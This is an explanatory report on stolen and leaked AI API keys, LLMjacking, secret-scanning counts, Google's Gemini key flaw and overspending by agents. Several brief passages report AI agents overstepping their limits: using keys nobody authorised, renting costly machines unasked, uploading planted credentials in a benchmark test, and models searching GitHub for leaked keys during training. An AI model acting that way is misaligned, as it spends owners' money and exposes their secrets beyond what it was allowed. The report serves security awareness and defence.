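# Leaked API keys and runaway spending by autonomous AI agents

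## How an API key becomes a bill

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use a service run by another organisation. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the paying account, and any program that presents the key can use the service. Companies that sell access to AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, issue keys to their customers and charge them for the amount they use, usually afterwards. This is called metered billing, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computers on much the same terms. Anyone who gets hold of a key can therefore run up charges on somebody else's account.

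Thieves were running up such charges before AI agents were common, but agents have made the problem larger. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code or calling services, towards a goal. To do useful work, it needs credentials, which are anything that proves the right to use a system, such as an API key, a cloud access key, a session token or a password. An agent can also make thousands of small purchases without anyone checking them. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day during 2026, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

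### From request to charge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a software bug, and the agent's model runs on Anthropic's servers. The agent's program first reads the API key, usually from a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts). Anthropic's developer guide *Authentication* gives the variable's name as ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, and the company's software library reads it automatically. The program then sends Anthropic's server the key, the developer's instructions, the relevant code and a record of the steps so far. The server matches the key to an account and runs the model. The agent acts on the reply, perhaps by opening a file or running a test, and sends another request with the same key. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

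The provider measures each round in tokens, the small chunks into which a model's software breaks text. OpenAI adds up the charge from three counts, each with its own price:

charge = input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Input is what the agent sends, and output is what the model writes. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and it costs much less than new input. Some tools that a model can call, such as web search, may have a separate fee.

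Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A request with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 48 cents, of which 40 cents is for input and 8 cents for output. If 45,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about 13 cents. The uncached request would cost 60 cents at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

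None of these amounts would worry a business, and the customer does not see them one at a time. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can consume, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work. They instead tally usage and bill on a cycle, so a victim may learn of a theft only after the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

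### Why a copied key works

Anthropic's guide describes an API key as a static secret that works as a "bearer token" (a credential, not a unit of text). "Bearer" means that anyone who has the key can use it. The server can check that the key is valid, but can't tell from the key who is presenting it. "Static" means that the key stays the same from one request to the next, so a thief needs only one copy. The owner's copy still works after a theft, so nothing appears to be missing.

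Traffic from a stolen key can look normal. OpenAI sets rate limits by organisation and project, not by individual user, so a thief's requests count towards the same allowance as the owner's.

Keys are also easy to expose by accident. If a web page calls a model directly, the key is in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. For this reason, Anthropic tells customers to keep the key on their own server.

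An owner can make a copied key less useful by shortening its life or narrowing its scope. Anthropic's customers choose an expiry when they create a key: three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days, a custom period, or never. They can also tie the key to one workspace, a division of the account that can have its own limits, and refuse requests from unfamiliar IP addresses. An older type of Anthropic key belongs to a workspace rather than a person and keeps working after the employee who created it leaves.

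InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a case in which the scope of the keys' permissions made a large difference to the bill. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had taken static access keys from one of its rented machines and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the switch customers used to enable models one by one. If the keys had been limited to Haiku, the attackers could have used them to run only that cheaper model.

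Providers now offer a way to avoid storing a key. OpenAI describes its method in *Workload identity federation*. The machine running a program obtains a signed, short-lived statement of its identity from a cloud platform or similar service that the customer already uses. The program sends this statement to OpenAI, which verifies it and looks for a matching rule written by the customer's administrator. If exactly one rule matches, OpenAI returns a temporary credential, which lasts an hour in the company's example. The administrator can restrict that credential to fewer functions than the underlying account allows.

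A thief who copies the temporary credential can use it only until it expires. Anthropic, which runs a similar system, warns that this protection can be lost if a permanent cloud key can produce new identity statements, because a thief will steal that key instead. Temporary credentials also do little to stop an agent with proper access from overspending. Anthropic's software renews them automatically, so an agent in a loop can keep spending for as long as the program runs.

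### Who spends the money

Theft is the most familiar of the three threats, and the only one that always involves an adversary. An outsider copies a key and uses it or sells access to it, and has no reason to limit the spending. In March 2026, thieves took a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers were using an exposed credential in a resale service within minutes.

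In other cases, which need not involve an attacker, the agent itself spends with a key that nobody told it to use. An agent searching a developer's files for a way past an obstacle may find a key the developer put there for a different job. The key is genuine and the agent is running on the owner's machine, so the provider has no obvious reason to refuse the request. The agent lacks authority to spend, meaning the account holder's permission to incur the cost, but a bare API key has no place to record that permission.

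Even ordinary software selects credentials based on what it finds. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can log in by several methods, and if either of two environment variables is present, it chooses identity federation over any API key or stored login. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice covers the case where Codex "uses another credential". This choice follows a fixed rule in the program, unlike an agent's decision to try a key it has found, but either can result in a charge to an account the user did not have in mind.

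The remaining threat is an agent that overspends within the access it was given. InfoQ describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a small hobbyist network. The agent rented a set of large machines, then duplicated them, and the operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30. The agent had permission for everything it did, and nobody had attacked it. But an outsider can also provoke this kind of overspending deliberately. An attack that harms the victim by running up their bill is called denial of wallet.

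Replacing a leaked key shuts out the thief, but it doesn't stop an overspending agent that is given the new key. Limiting a key's permissions helps in both cases, because neither a criminal nor a careless agent can rent large machines with a key that doesn't allow it. To set those limits, someone has to know in advance what the agent will need.

### Rate multiplied by time

In all three situations the size of the loss follows from one formula:

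loss = rate of spending × time until it is stopped

An agent that repeats the 48-cent request from above once a minute spends $28.80 an hour. If it falls into a loop at six o'clock on Friday evening and its owner returns at nine on Monday morning, it will have spent about $1,814 over 63 hours. The rate can also jump, because an agent can start other agents, known as sub-agents, to do parts of its task. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand of them. A hundred sub-agents, each working at the same pace, would spend $2,880 an hour.

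Three common controls act on different parts of the formula. A rate limit restricts requests or tokens per unit of time. A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold but does not stop further use. A spending cap is meant to block further use once the account has spent a set amount. OpenAI makes the alert and the cap separate settings, and warns in *Spend limits* that even the cap does not take effect instantly.

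An alert limits the loss only if somebody reads it and acts, and it can arrive late. AWS's budget tools rely on billing data that, according to InfoQ, can lag spending by up to 24 hours.

Published limits allow an estimate of how fast a thief could spend. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists customer tiers, each with a monthly spending cap and a maximum number of tokens per minute for each model. The table multiplies those token maximums by Fable 5.2's list prices, assuming the thief uses the whole allowance without a break.

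| Tier | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Cost per hour | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 100,000 | $480 | $500 | about 1 hour |
| Build | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,440 | $1,000 | about 42 minutes |
| Scale | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $3,840 | $200,000 | about 52 hours |

On the two lower tiers, the cap is the main limit on the owner's losses, keeping them to about $1,000 if it holds. At the Scale tier, a thief could spend about $92,000 in a day, close to the daily figure Mandiant reported from real cases. A credential that expired after an hour would reduce that to $3,840. Customers can also set a lower cap, which on a large account matters much more than the default.

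These figures are rough. Real traffic seldom fills both allowances at once, and Anthropic also restricts how sharply an account's usage can rise, so a thief would need some time to reach full speed. But most of Anthropic's current models have separate allowances, which a thief could use at the same time, and tokens read from the cache cost money without counting towards the rate limit. The largest customers have no standard monthly cap and negotiate their limits with Anthropic individually.

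### Compared with cryptocurrency mining

Before AI models were worth stealing, criminals who broke into cloud accounts often used the computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which means performing calculations that a digital currency rewards with new coins. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* attributed more than $8,100 worth of mined coins to a group called TeamTNT and put the cost to its victims at more than $430,000, or about $53 for every $1 the group earned.

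Using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking, after large language models; Unit 42 calls it token jacking. It is more profitable for the thief than mining cryptocurrency because people already want to buy model access. A miner earns only what the coins are worth, however much the machines cost to rent. A thief with a model key can sell the access itself, and Unit 42 has found grey-market vendors offering it at a fraction of the retail price. If that fraction is one tenth, the sellers take in $1 for every $10 billed to the victim, about five times the miner's return, though they may have to share it with whoever stole the key.

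Stealing model access also takes less work than cryptomining. A miner has to start machines on the victim's account, keep them hidden and turn the output into money over several days. A model thief relies on the provider for the expensive infrastructure, though resellers do operate servers that pass along their customers' requests, so InfoQ's article exaggerates slightly in saying that the thief has no infrastructure to run. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, an article for Sysdig, calls the practice "the new cryptomining", and Google expects criminals to prioritize it over mining. Both companies sell security services, and Google's forecast doesn't show how many attacks have occurred, but the difference in returns makes the forecast plausible.

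LLMjacking is somewhat harder to conceal than mining, which tends to consume resources gradually. LLMjacking can produce a large spike within hours, and $14,000 in charges in one day is hard to overlook on an account that normally costs $15 a month. The spike only helps the victim, though, if the billing figures arrive in time to limit the loss.

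## How many keys leak: what secret scanning finds

People sometimes publish their API keys by accident. The best-studied place for these accidents is GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. Developers keep each project in a repository, which holds the files and a history of changes, and save their changes in batches called commits. Anyone can copy a key from a public repository without breaking into anything. Deleting the key in a later commit doesn't help much, because the old version stays in the history.

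Security companies call the credentials they find this way "secrets", and several sell software that searches for them. One of these companies, GitGuardian, publishes a much-cited annual count of leaked secrets, most recently in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Alarming numbers help GitGuardian sell its software, so its methods need a close look.

### How a scanner recognises a key

A scanner first compares the code with known patterns, because many providers issue keys in a fixed format. Google's API keys, for example, start with AIzaSy. In 2025, 55.4% of the secrets that GitGuardian found matched a particular provider's format.

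Passwords and many other credentials have no fixed format. For these, the scanner looks at the surrounding code and checks how random the string is. A common measure of randomness is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of the string made up of a given character, and the sum runs over all distinct characters. A string of one letter repeated 32 times scores 0 bits per character, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. Harmless strings such as file checksums can also look random, so GitGuardian uses a machine-learning filter to remove likely false alarms.

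Finally, the scanner can test whether the key is live by sending the provider a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account the key belongs to, and checking whether the provider accepts it. Some types of secret can't be tested this way. GitGuardian had 1.3 million secrets that it could not test, and its headline count is not a count of working keys.

Secret scanners often flag strings that aren't secrets. GitHub, which sells a scanner, cites a 2023 comparison by researchers at North Carolina State University in which 75% of its scanner's findings were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. Even a real match can be useless to a thief. GitHub's security team found more than 20,000 secrets in the company's own 15,000 repositories, but Recachinas (2026) reports that 90% of the alerts were for inactive test data.

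GitGuardian estimates from its own evaluation that its filter is about 99% precise. A year earlier, the company had reported 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, a figure that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes as "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian has since reprocessed its old data with the filter, and the growth rate it now gives implies about 21.4 million secrets for 2024, a tenth less.

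### What leaked in 2025

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total rose because people published more code. Commits increased by 43%, to 1.94 billion, while secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Many of these people were beginners, as 54% of the year's active developers made their first commit in 2025.

Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to 1,275,105, or about 4.5% of the total. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Leaks of keys for OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, rose by 4,661%. Better detection may account for part of the overall rise, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. Some of the services provide search or monitoring, so not all of these keys would let a thief run a model.

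Agent configuration files are also a new source of leaked keys. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024, and users often store the tools' credentials in these files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 still worked when it tested them. It partly blames official setup guides with instructions to write the key directly into the file.

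*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or similar long-lived credentials. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue limited, temporary credentials instead.

### Commits written with Claude Code

GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The company identified these commits by a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message that gives an Anthropic email address. A developer can delete that line, which makes the commit look like human work. If AI assistance makes leaks more common, this mislabelling would make the gap look smaller than it is.

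Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. These monthly figures are hard to reconcile with the annual average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, because an average can't be higher than the highest month. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy. If its monthly figures are right, the annual average was well below 3.2%, since roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits were made in December.

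Commit size could explain much of the difference. From April, Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, giving a key more lines in which to appear. Adjusting for length would reduce the August gap from 2.4 times the human rate to about 1.2 times. GitGuardian contradicts itself about the later months, writing both that the lengths evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger. If they remained larger, by December they contained fewer leaked secrets per line than human commits.

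The type of project may also matter. People who use a coding agent are probably more likely to be building something that calls paid AI services, which gives them more keys to leak. Inexperience is another plausible cause, but GitGuardian didn't compare Claude Code users with similar developers working on similar projects. Inexperience also doesn't easily explain why the rate fell while the tool was spreading to many more people. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the decline seems to have begun before then.

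An agent can leak a key it didn't write. In a test from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a healthcare project and upload the code. The testers had planted fake credentials in the files and did not tell the agent they would check for them afterwards. The agent noticed credentials in a settings file and called them "not relevant". It later saw another key written into a program. More than 300 steps after that, it uploaded the program with the key still inside, and it got full marks for the task it was given.

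One run can't show how often this happens, but it weakens GitGuardian's argument that the developer "remains firmly in control of the commit", because the developer may never look at the files an agent uploads.

### What other counts show

Other evidence confirms that leaks are common, though much of it also comes from companies that sell scanners. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets across its site in 2024, well above GitGuardian's figure for public commits. Academic studies are smaller. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites one that detected 142,479 passwords in 64,045 repositories, and a survey in which 30.3% of developers had encountered a leak. Neither study can be used to check GitGuardian's growth rates.

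In *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), the rival scanning company Truffle Security counted only credentials that still worked. Its researchers searched a copy of 224 million public repositories collected up to August 2025, and in July 2026 they tested the credentials they had found. They searched only the current version of each repository's main branch, so the count of 543,699 excludes working keys that survive only in older versions.

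Truffle Security also reports that leaks are becoming more common, rising from 3.72 live credentials per million files in 2014 to 11.62 in 2025. Part of this rise may be because owners have had more than a decade to cancel the keys they leaked in 2014, so fewer of those still work.

The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) describes a scan of 7.25 million repositories on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site. The scan found about 3.6 working credentials per 1,000 repositories, compared with 2.4 in Truffle Security's GitHub data.

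Some leaked keys also have very broad permissions. *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Still Active* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 9,308 working AWS keys, 768 of which gave full administrative control of a company's cloud account. A thief with one of those 768 keys could rent machines as well as run models.

### Leaks outside public code

Companies are less careful with code they expect to keep private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A thief who gets into a company's network can collect these secrets, and so can an AI agent with ordinary access to it.

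Staff also paste keys into chat messages and support tickets, often while trying to fix something urgently. In GitGuardian's data on organisations, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so a company that scans only its code would miss them. Only 4% involved a secret that appeared both in code and in these tools.

Agents can also leak keys without leaving a file to scan. An agent can print a key while running a command, and the model then reads the output. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repository scanners examine stored files and can miss such temporary output. There is not yet a good benchmark for how often agents expose keys this way under realistic conditions.

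Attackers can also steal keys directly from developers' machines. Most software relies on packages, code that other people publish for reuse, and installing a package can run code on the developer's computer. An attacker who takes over a popular package, or publishes one with a similar name, can use that code to find credentials on the computer and send them to the attacker. Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious packages built to steal credentials from cloud accounts and from the automated systems that build and test software. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' models in a common format. LiteLLM was a valuable target because a machine that uses it may hold keys for several model providers.

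GitGuardian examined the data that one such campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, stole from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have achieved little. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build systems rather than personal computers.

Coding agents have given attackers another way to get credentials. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that attackers planted malware in Microsoft's repositories to steal credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories in response.

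### Blocking and revoking leaked keys

GitHub's push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognises a secret, though the developer can override the block. GitHub turned this on by default for public repositories in February 2024. Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the types of credential it recognises reach public code.

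51.8% of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan were of types that GitHub's push protection doesn't block by default. Some are database passwords with no distinctive format. GitHub deliberately lets Google API keys through because website owners are supposed to publish some of them, such as those for Google Maps. A key for Google's Gemini models can look the same, and Truffle Security has found thousands of public Google keys that also work for Gemini.

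Once a key is public, its owner or the provider has to revoke it so that no copy works. GitHub automatically reports many types of leaked key to the companies that issued them, including AWS and OpenAI, but it does not require those companies to revoke the keys. Truffle Security found a working AWS key in a file that nobody had changed since November 2009.

Strangers find new leaks much faster than that. For *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026), Codatus put AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and peternovakdev, who ran the test, said most first uses came at around eight. Not everyone who used the keys was a thief. The busiest only asked AWS to identify the account. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center published AWS keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts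 to use them came from a single company.

Some attackers now use AI agents to both find and exploit leaked credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes criminals who searched GitHub for credentials with ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven security testing. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, recounts a case in which the agent began copying a victim's data five minutes after it started searching. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds. That attacker wanted data, but an agent could search for model keys in the same way. OpenAI's own models looked for leaked API keys on GitHub during training, according to *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026).

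Owners tend to revoke a leaked key within days or leave it active for years. Leon followed 10,000 leaked secrets for a month in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*. After 31 days, 74% still worked, and owners who did revoke a key most often did so in the first three days. A month of data can't show that the rest are never revoked, as the title claims, but GitGuardian's longer record also suggests that most stay active for years. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026.

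Most of these surviving keys have probably not produced a huge bill, because that would have given the owner a strong reason to cancel the key. Some may belong to abandoned accounts or give access to very little. The number of live keys is therefore a poor measure of how much money thieves are taking, although any key that can still incur charges remains a risk.

Many owners try to fix a leak and fail. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* traced more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites. Most of the developers who tried to fix a leak had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which stops a copied key from working. Revoking a key can be awkward because every program that uses it needs a new key, and the owner may not know where all those programs are.

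Even large companies can fail to replace stolen credentials. In May 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious packages, which the package site soon removed. Microsoft apparently didn't replace the credentials, and TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that what seems to be the same group used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

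## Google's public keys that began to pay for Gemini

Google's customers deliberately put some of the working keys on public web pages. For more than a decade, Google had told them that certain API keys were not secret and could appear in a page's code. It later let many of the same keys give access to its Gemini AI models, so a stranger who copied one could charge Gemini use to its owner.

### How a Maps key became a Gemini key

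When a website displays a Google map, Google uses an API key to identify which customer to bill. The visitor's browser requests the map, so the key has to be in the code that the browser downloads, and Google instructed Maps developers to paste it into the page. Google wrote in its security checklist for Firebase, its set of tools for building apps, that "API keys for Firebase services are not secret", according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026). Someone who copied a Maps key could load maps at the owner's expense, but could not use it to read private files.

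Google Cloud groups a customer's keys into projects. Each project also has a list of the services that the customer has enabled, and two settings decide what a key can do:

services a key can use = services the key allows ∩ services enabled in the project

The symbol ∩ means that a service must be on both lists. New keys were "unrestricted" by default, meaning they allowed every service. Such a key could use any service the project had enabled, including those Google introduced years after issuing the key.

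In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes how this could go wrong. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it in a web page, as Google advised. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to build an internal prototype. The key on the web page now works for Gemini too. Nobody has edited the key or the page, and Google has not sent a warning or asked for confirmation.

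An attacker only has to open the page's source code, copy the key and send Google a request. They can then run Gemini models at the owner's expense, use up the owner's allowance so that the owner's programs stop working, or read files the owner has uploaded to Gemini. *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* (2026), by the cloud consultancy DoiT, describes thieves who used copied keys to generate Gemini content quickly and then disappeared.

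Leon argues that this was a security flaw in Google's system and not a mistake by its customers, because the key was harmless when the developer published it. Google had a partial defence, since its Maps instructions, quoted by PPC Land, also told developers to "restrict the API key before using it in production", and a key restricted to Maps would never have worked for Gemini. But Google made the unsafe setting the default, and a developer publishing a key for maps had no reason to expect that it would later give access to an AI model.

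Some developers followed the advice by restricting their keys to requests from a particular website, which gave them little protection. Google relies on the browser to report which site a request came from, and an attacker can write a program that reports an allowed site.

### Counting the exposed keys

Leon and his colleagues at Truffle Security looked for affected keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That edition held about 700 tebibytes of data (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte). They found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and recruitment firms.

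The researchers tested the keys by asking Gemini to list its available models (Willison, 2026). A successful reply shows that Gemini accepts the key, but not that anyone has abused it. The count is also incomplete because Common Crawl does not cover the whole web or the code inside phone apps.

Some of the keys belonged to Google. One was in the code of a Google product's public website. The researchers used archived copies of the page from the Internet Archive to show that the key had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used AI, but a request made with the key returned a list of Gemini models.

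Two security companies looked for the same problem in Android apps. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports that 39.5% of the 250,000 apps it scanned contained a Google API key. That is about 99,000 apps, fewer than the title suggests. They contained more than 35,000 different keys, but Quokka counted Google keys of every kind and did not report how many worked for Gemini.

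CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API keys in top Android apps now expose Gemini AI* gives a much smaller figure, because CloudSEK tested each key against Gemini. It found 32 working keys in 22 (0.22%) of the 10,000 most-installed Android apps. At that rate, about 550 apps in Quokka's sample would be affected, though this is a rough estimate because the most popular apps may not be typical. But the 22 apps had more than 500 million installations combined, and they included Google Pay for Business, another of Google's own products.

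### Google's first response

Truffle Security reported the flaw to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the system was working as intended. The researchers objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, it had started to block access to Gemini through the exposed keys and had promised to fix the underlying cause before Truffle Security published its findings.

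In January, Google classified the flaw as a "READ" privilege escalation, a label that covers access to data but not the cost to the owner. It was still working on the fix in February. Truffle Security had given Google 90 days, which ended on 19 February, and published its findings on 26 February.

### The $82,314 bill

Two weeks before that publication, thieves ran up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges on the account of a three-person software firm in Mexico. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* dates the theft to 11 and 12 February. In roughly 48 hours, the firm incurred 457 times its usual monthly bill of about $180. Most of the charges were for text and images from Gemini 3 Pro.

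One of the developers described the theft on Reddit. He said the team had deleted the key, turned off the Gemini API, replaced its other credentials and opened a support case. A Google representative replied that, under the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials. The developer feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt his firm.

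He argued that Google should have recognised the sudden increase as abuse and frozen the account until someone could review it. He also asked for a spending cap on each API, according to *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* in Tom's Hardware. The firm filed a complaint with the FBI and planned to ask Google for credits as a goodwill gesture. Google had not reduced the bill when Maruccia wrote, and neither side appears to have announced an outcome since.

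It is not known whether the flaw in Google's keys caused this theft. Several Reddit users suggested that it had. Truffle Security later included the case in a list of losses and wrote that the attackers had copied keys from public web pages, but it gave no evidence of how this key leaked. Others claimed that the developers had uploaded the key to a public site such as GitHub, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it.

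The firm's ordinary use of Gemini fits either explanation. Because Gemini was already enabled, an old, unrestricted key from the same project would have given a thief access to it. But the firm must also have had a key meant for Gemini, and a thief who found that one would not have needed the flaw. To settle the question, the firm or Google would have to publish when the stolen key was created, what it was for and where it had appeared.

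The timing doesn't settle it either. The thieves could not have learned of the flaw from Leon's article, which came out two weeks later, but they could have discovered it themselves.

### Cases with a clearer link to the flaw

In two other cases, the owners gave more detail about the key. The owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop described a bill of about $14,000 in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a discussion on Google's developer forum. The theft happened around 10 June 2026. The owner said there that the key had been made for Maps and was in the website's public code because Google had said to put it there. According to the owner, AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, then enabled Gemini in the project without notice. If this account is accurate, the shop's loss followed the same steps as Leon's example. The billing data also took ten hours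 to appear.

Another forum post, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blamed the bill on a Maps key created on 30 November 2018 for a project that was never used. Google approved a refund of $19,522.33 on 24 August 2026, but had not processed it by 10 September. Meanwhile, the reseller that had sold Google's services to the victim demanded payment in instalments, because Google had already taken the money from the reseller.

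The refund makes this victim's account more believable, although Google may have granted it without accepting the explanation. The post's author does not explain how attackers found a key from a project that had never gone live.

Other victims came forward after Leon's article. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a developer billed $1 million and a Canadian business owner billed $10,000, by their own accounts. Some large Gemini bills probably had other causes. In the discussion of the 2018 key, a self-described novice reported £14,500 of Gemini charges in one day, after using AI Studio to build an app and send its code to GitHub. That sounds more like an ordinary leak of a key that was always meant for Gemini.

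### New keys for Gemini

Google's permanent solution is a different type of key. The older type, which Google calls a standard key, identifies the project to bill but not the caller. The newer type, an authorization key or auth key, belongs to a service account, which is a Google Cloud identity for a program instead of a person. An administrator can set permissions for that identity, and the key works only for Gemini by default. Google also says it can quickly block any auth key it finds has leaked.

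Google introduced the change in stages during 2026. Most of the dates come from Truffle Security and Google. The date for new keys comes from *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide by Abbi Labs, a company that scans websites for exposed keys.

| Date | Change | Older keys that could still use Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Google blocked unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time | Unrestricted keys in recent use, and restricted keys that allowed Gemini |
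| 28 May | AI Studio began to create only auth keys | The same as before |
| 19 June | Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted standard keys | Restricted keys that allowed Gemini |
| September (planned) | Gemini would stop accepting all standard keys | None |

Google should perhaps have blocked the 2018 key at the first stage. Its owner wrote on 10 September that the theft had happened nearly three months earlier, which would be around mid-June. Either the key had been used recently or Google's block missed it.

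The June change dealt with the sequence in Leon's example. If a developer now enables Gemini in an old project, nobody can call it with an unrestricted Maps key from that project. But the change still let people call Gemini with a public key if the key's owner had explicitly allowed that.

Google's own advice could produce such a key. In its announcement of the June change, Google (2026) told customers to restrict their existing keys to the Gemini API or create new ones. A customer who chose the first option for a key used by a map on a public web page would have broken the map and left the key working for Gemini. Google's fuller documentation gives safer advice, telling customers who also use a key for other services to remove that key's access to Gemini and create a separate one.

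It is unclear whether Google met its September deadline. In early September, its documentation still described the rejection of all standard keys as a future change. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, lists only the rejection of unrestricted keys as in force. It also advises developers whose Gemini requests have started to fail to restrict the key, which would not work if Gemini had stopped accepting standard keys altogether. The guide may be out of date, but it suggests that Google had either delayed the final stage or not announced its completion widely.

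An auth key is still a bearer credential, so anyone who finds one in a web page can use it. PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows* reports that the newer Gemini keys start with "AQ." instead of "AIza", so a scanner could block them without also blocking the Maps keys that developers are supposed to publish.

The new system may also help owners stop a theft sooner. Aikido, a security company, found that a standard Google key can keep working for up to 23 minutes after its owner deletes it. At the Mexican theft's average rate of about $1,715 an hour, those 23 minutes would cost another $657. A deleted service account key, a separate kind of Google credential, stops working in about five seconds.

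A bill can grow by much more than that after the owner acts. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* mentions a user in Japan whose bill rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the API. A 23-minute delay is unlikely to account for the extra $84,000, so Google's billing system was probably still adding charges for earlier use.

Google has also tightened security for apps that call Gemini directly from a phone or browser through Firebase AI Logic. Firebase planned to require App Check for these apps from 2 November 2026, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). App Check tests whether a request comes from a genuine copy of the developer's app, so a copied key is not enough. Developers whose users still have older versions can postpone the requirement until 21 January 2027, but Firebase warns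 that this leaves their Gemini access open to abuse.

### When a key's power grows

Owners usually decide how carefully to protect a key when they create it, but the Google case shows why that decision can become outdated. The person who enables a new service may not know that an old key exists, and the person who published the key may have left the company. Leon advises owners to check their oldest keys first, because those are the most likely to have been published under Google's earlier advice.

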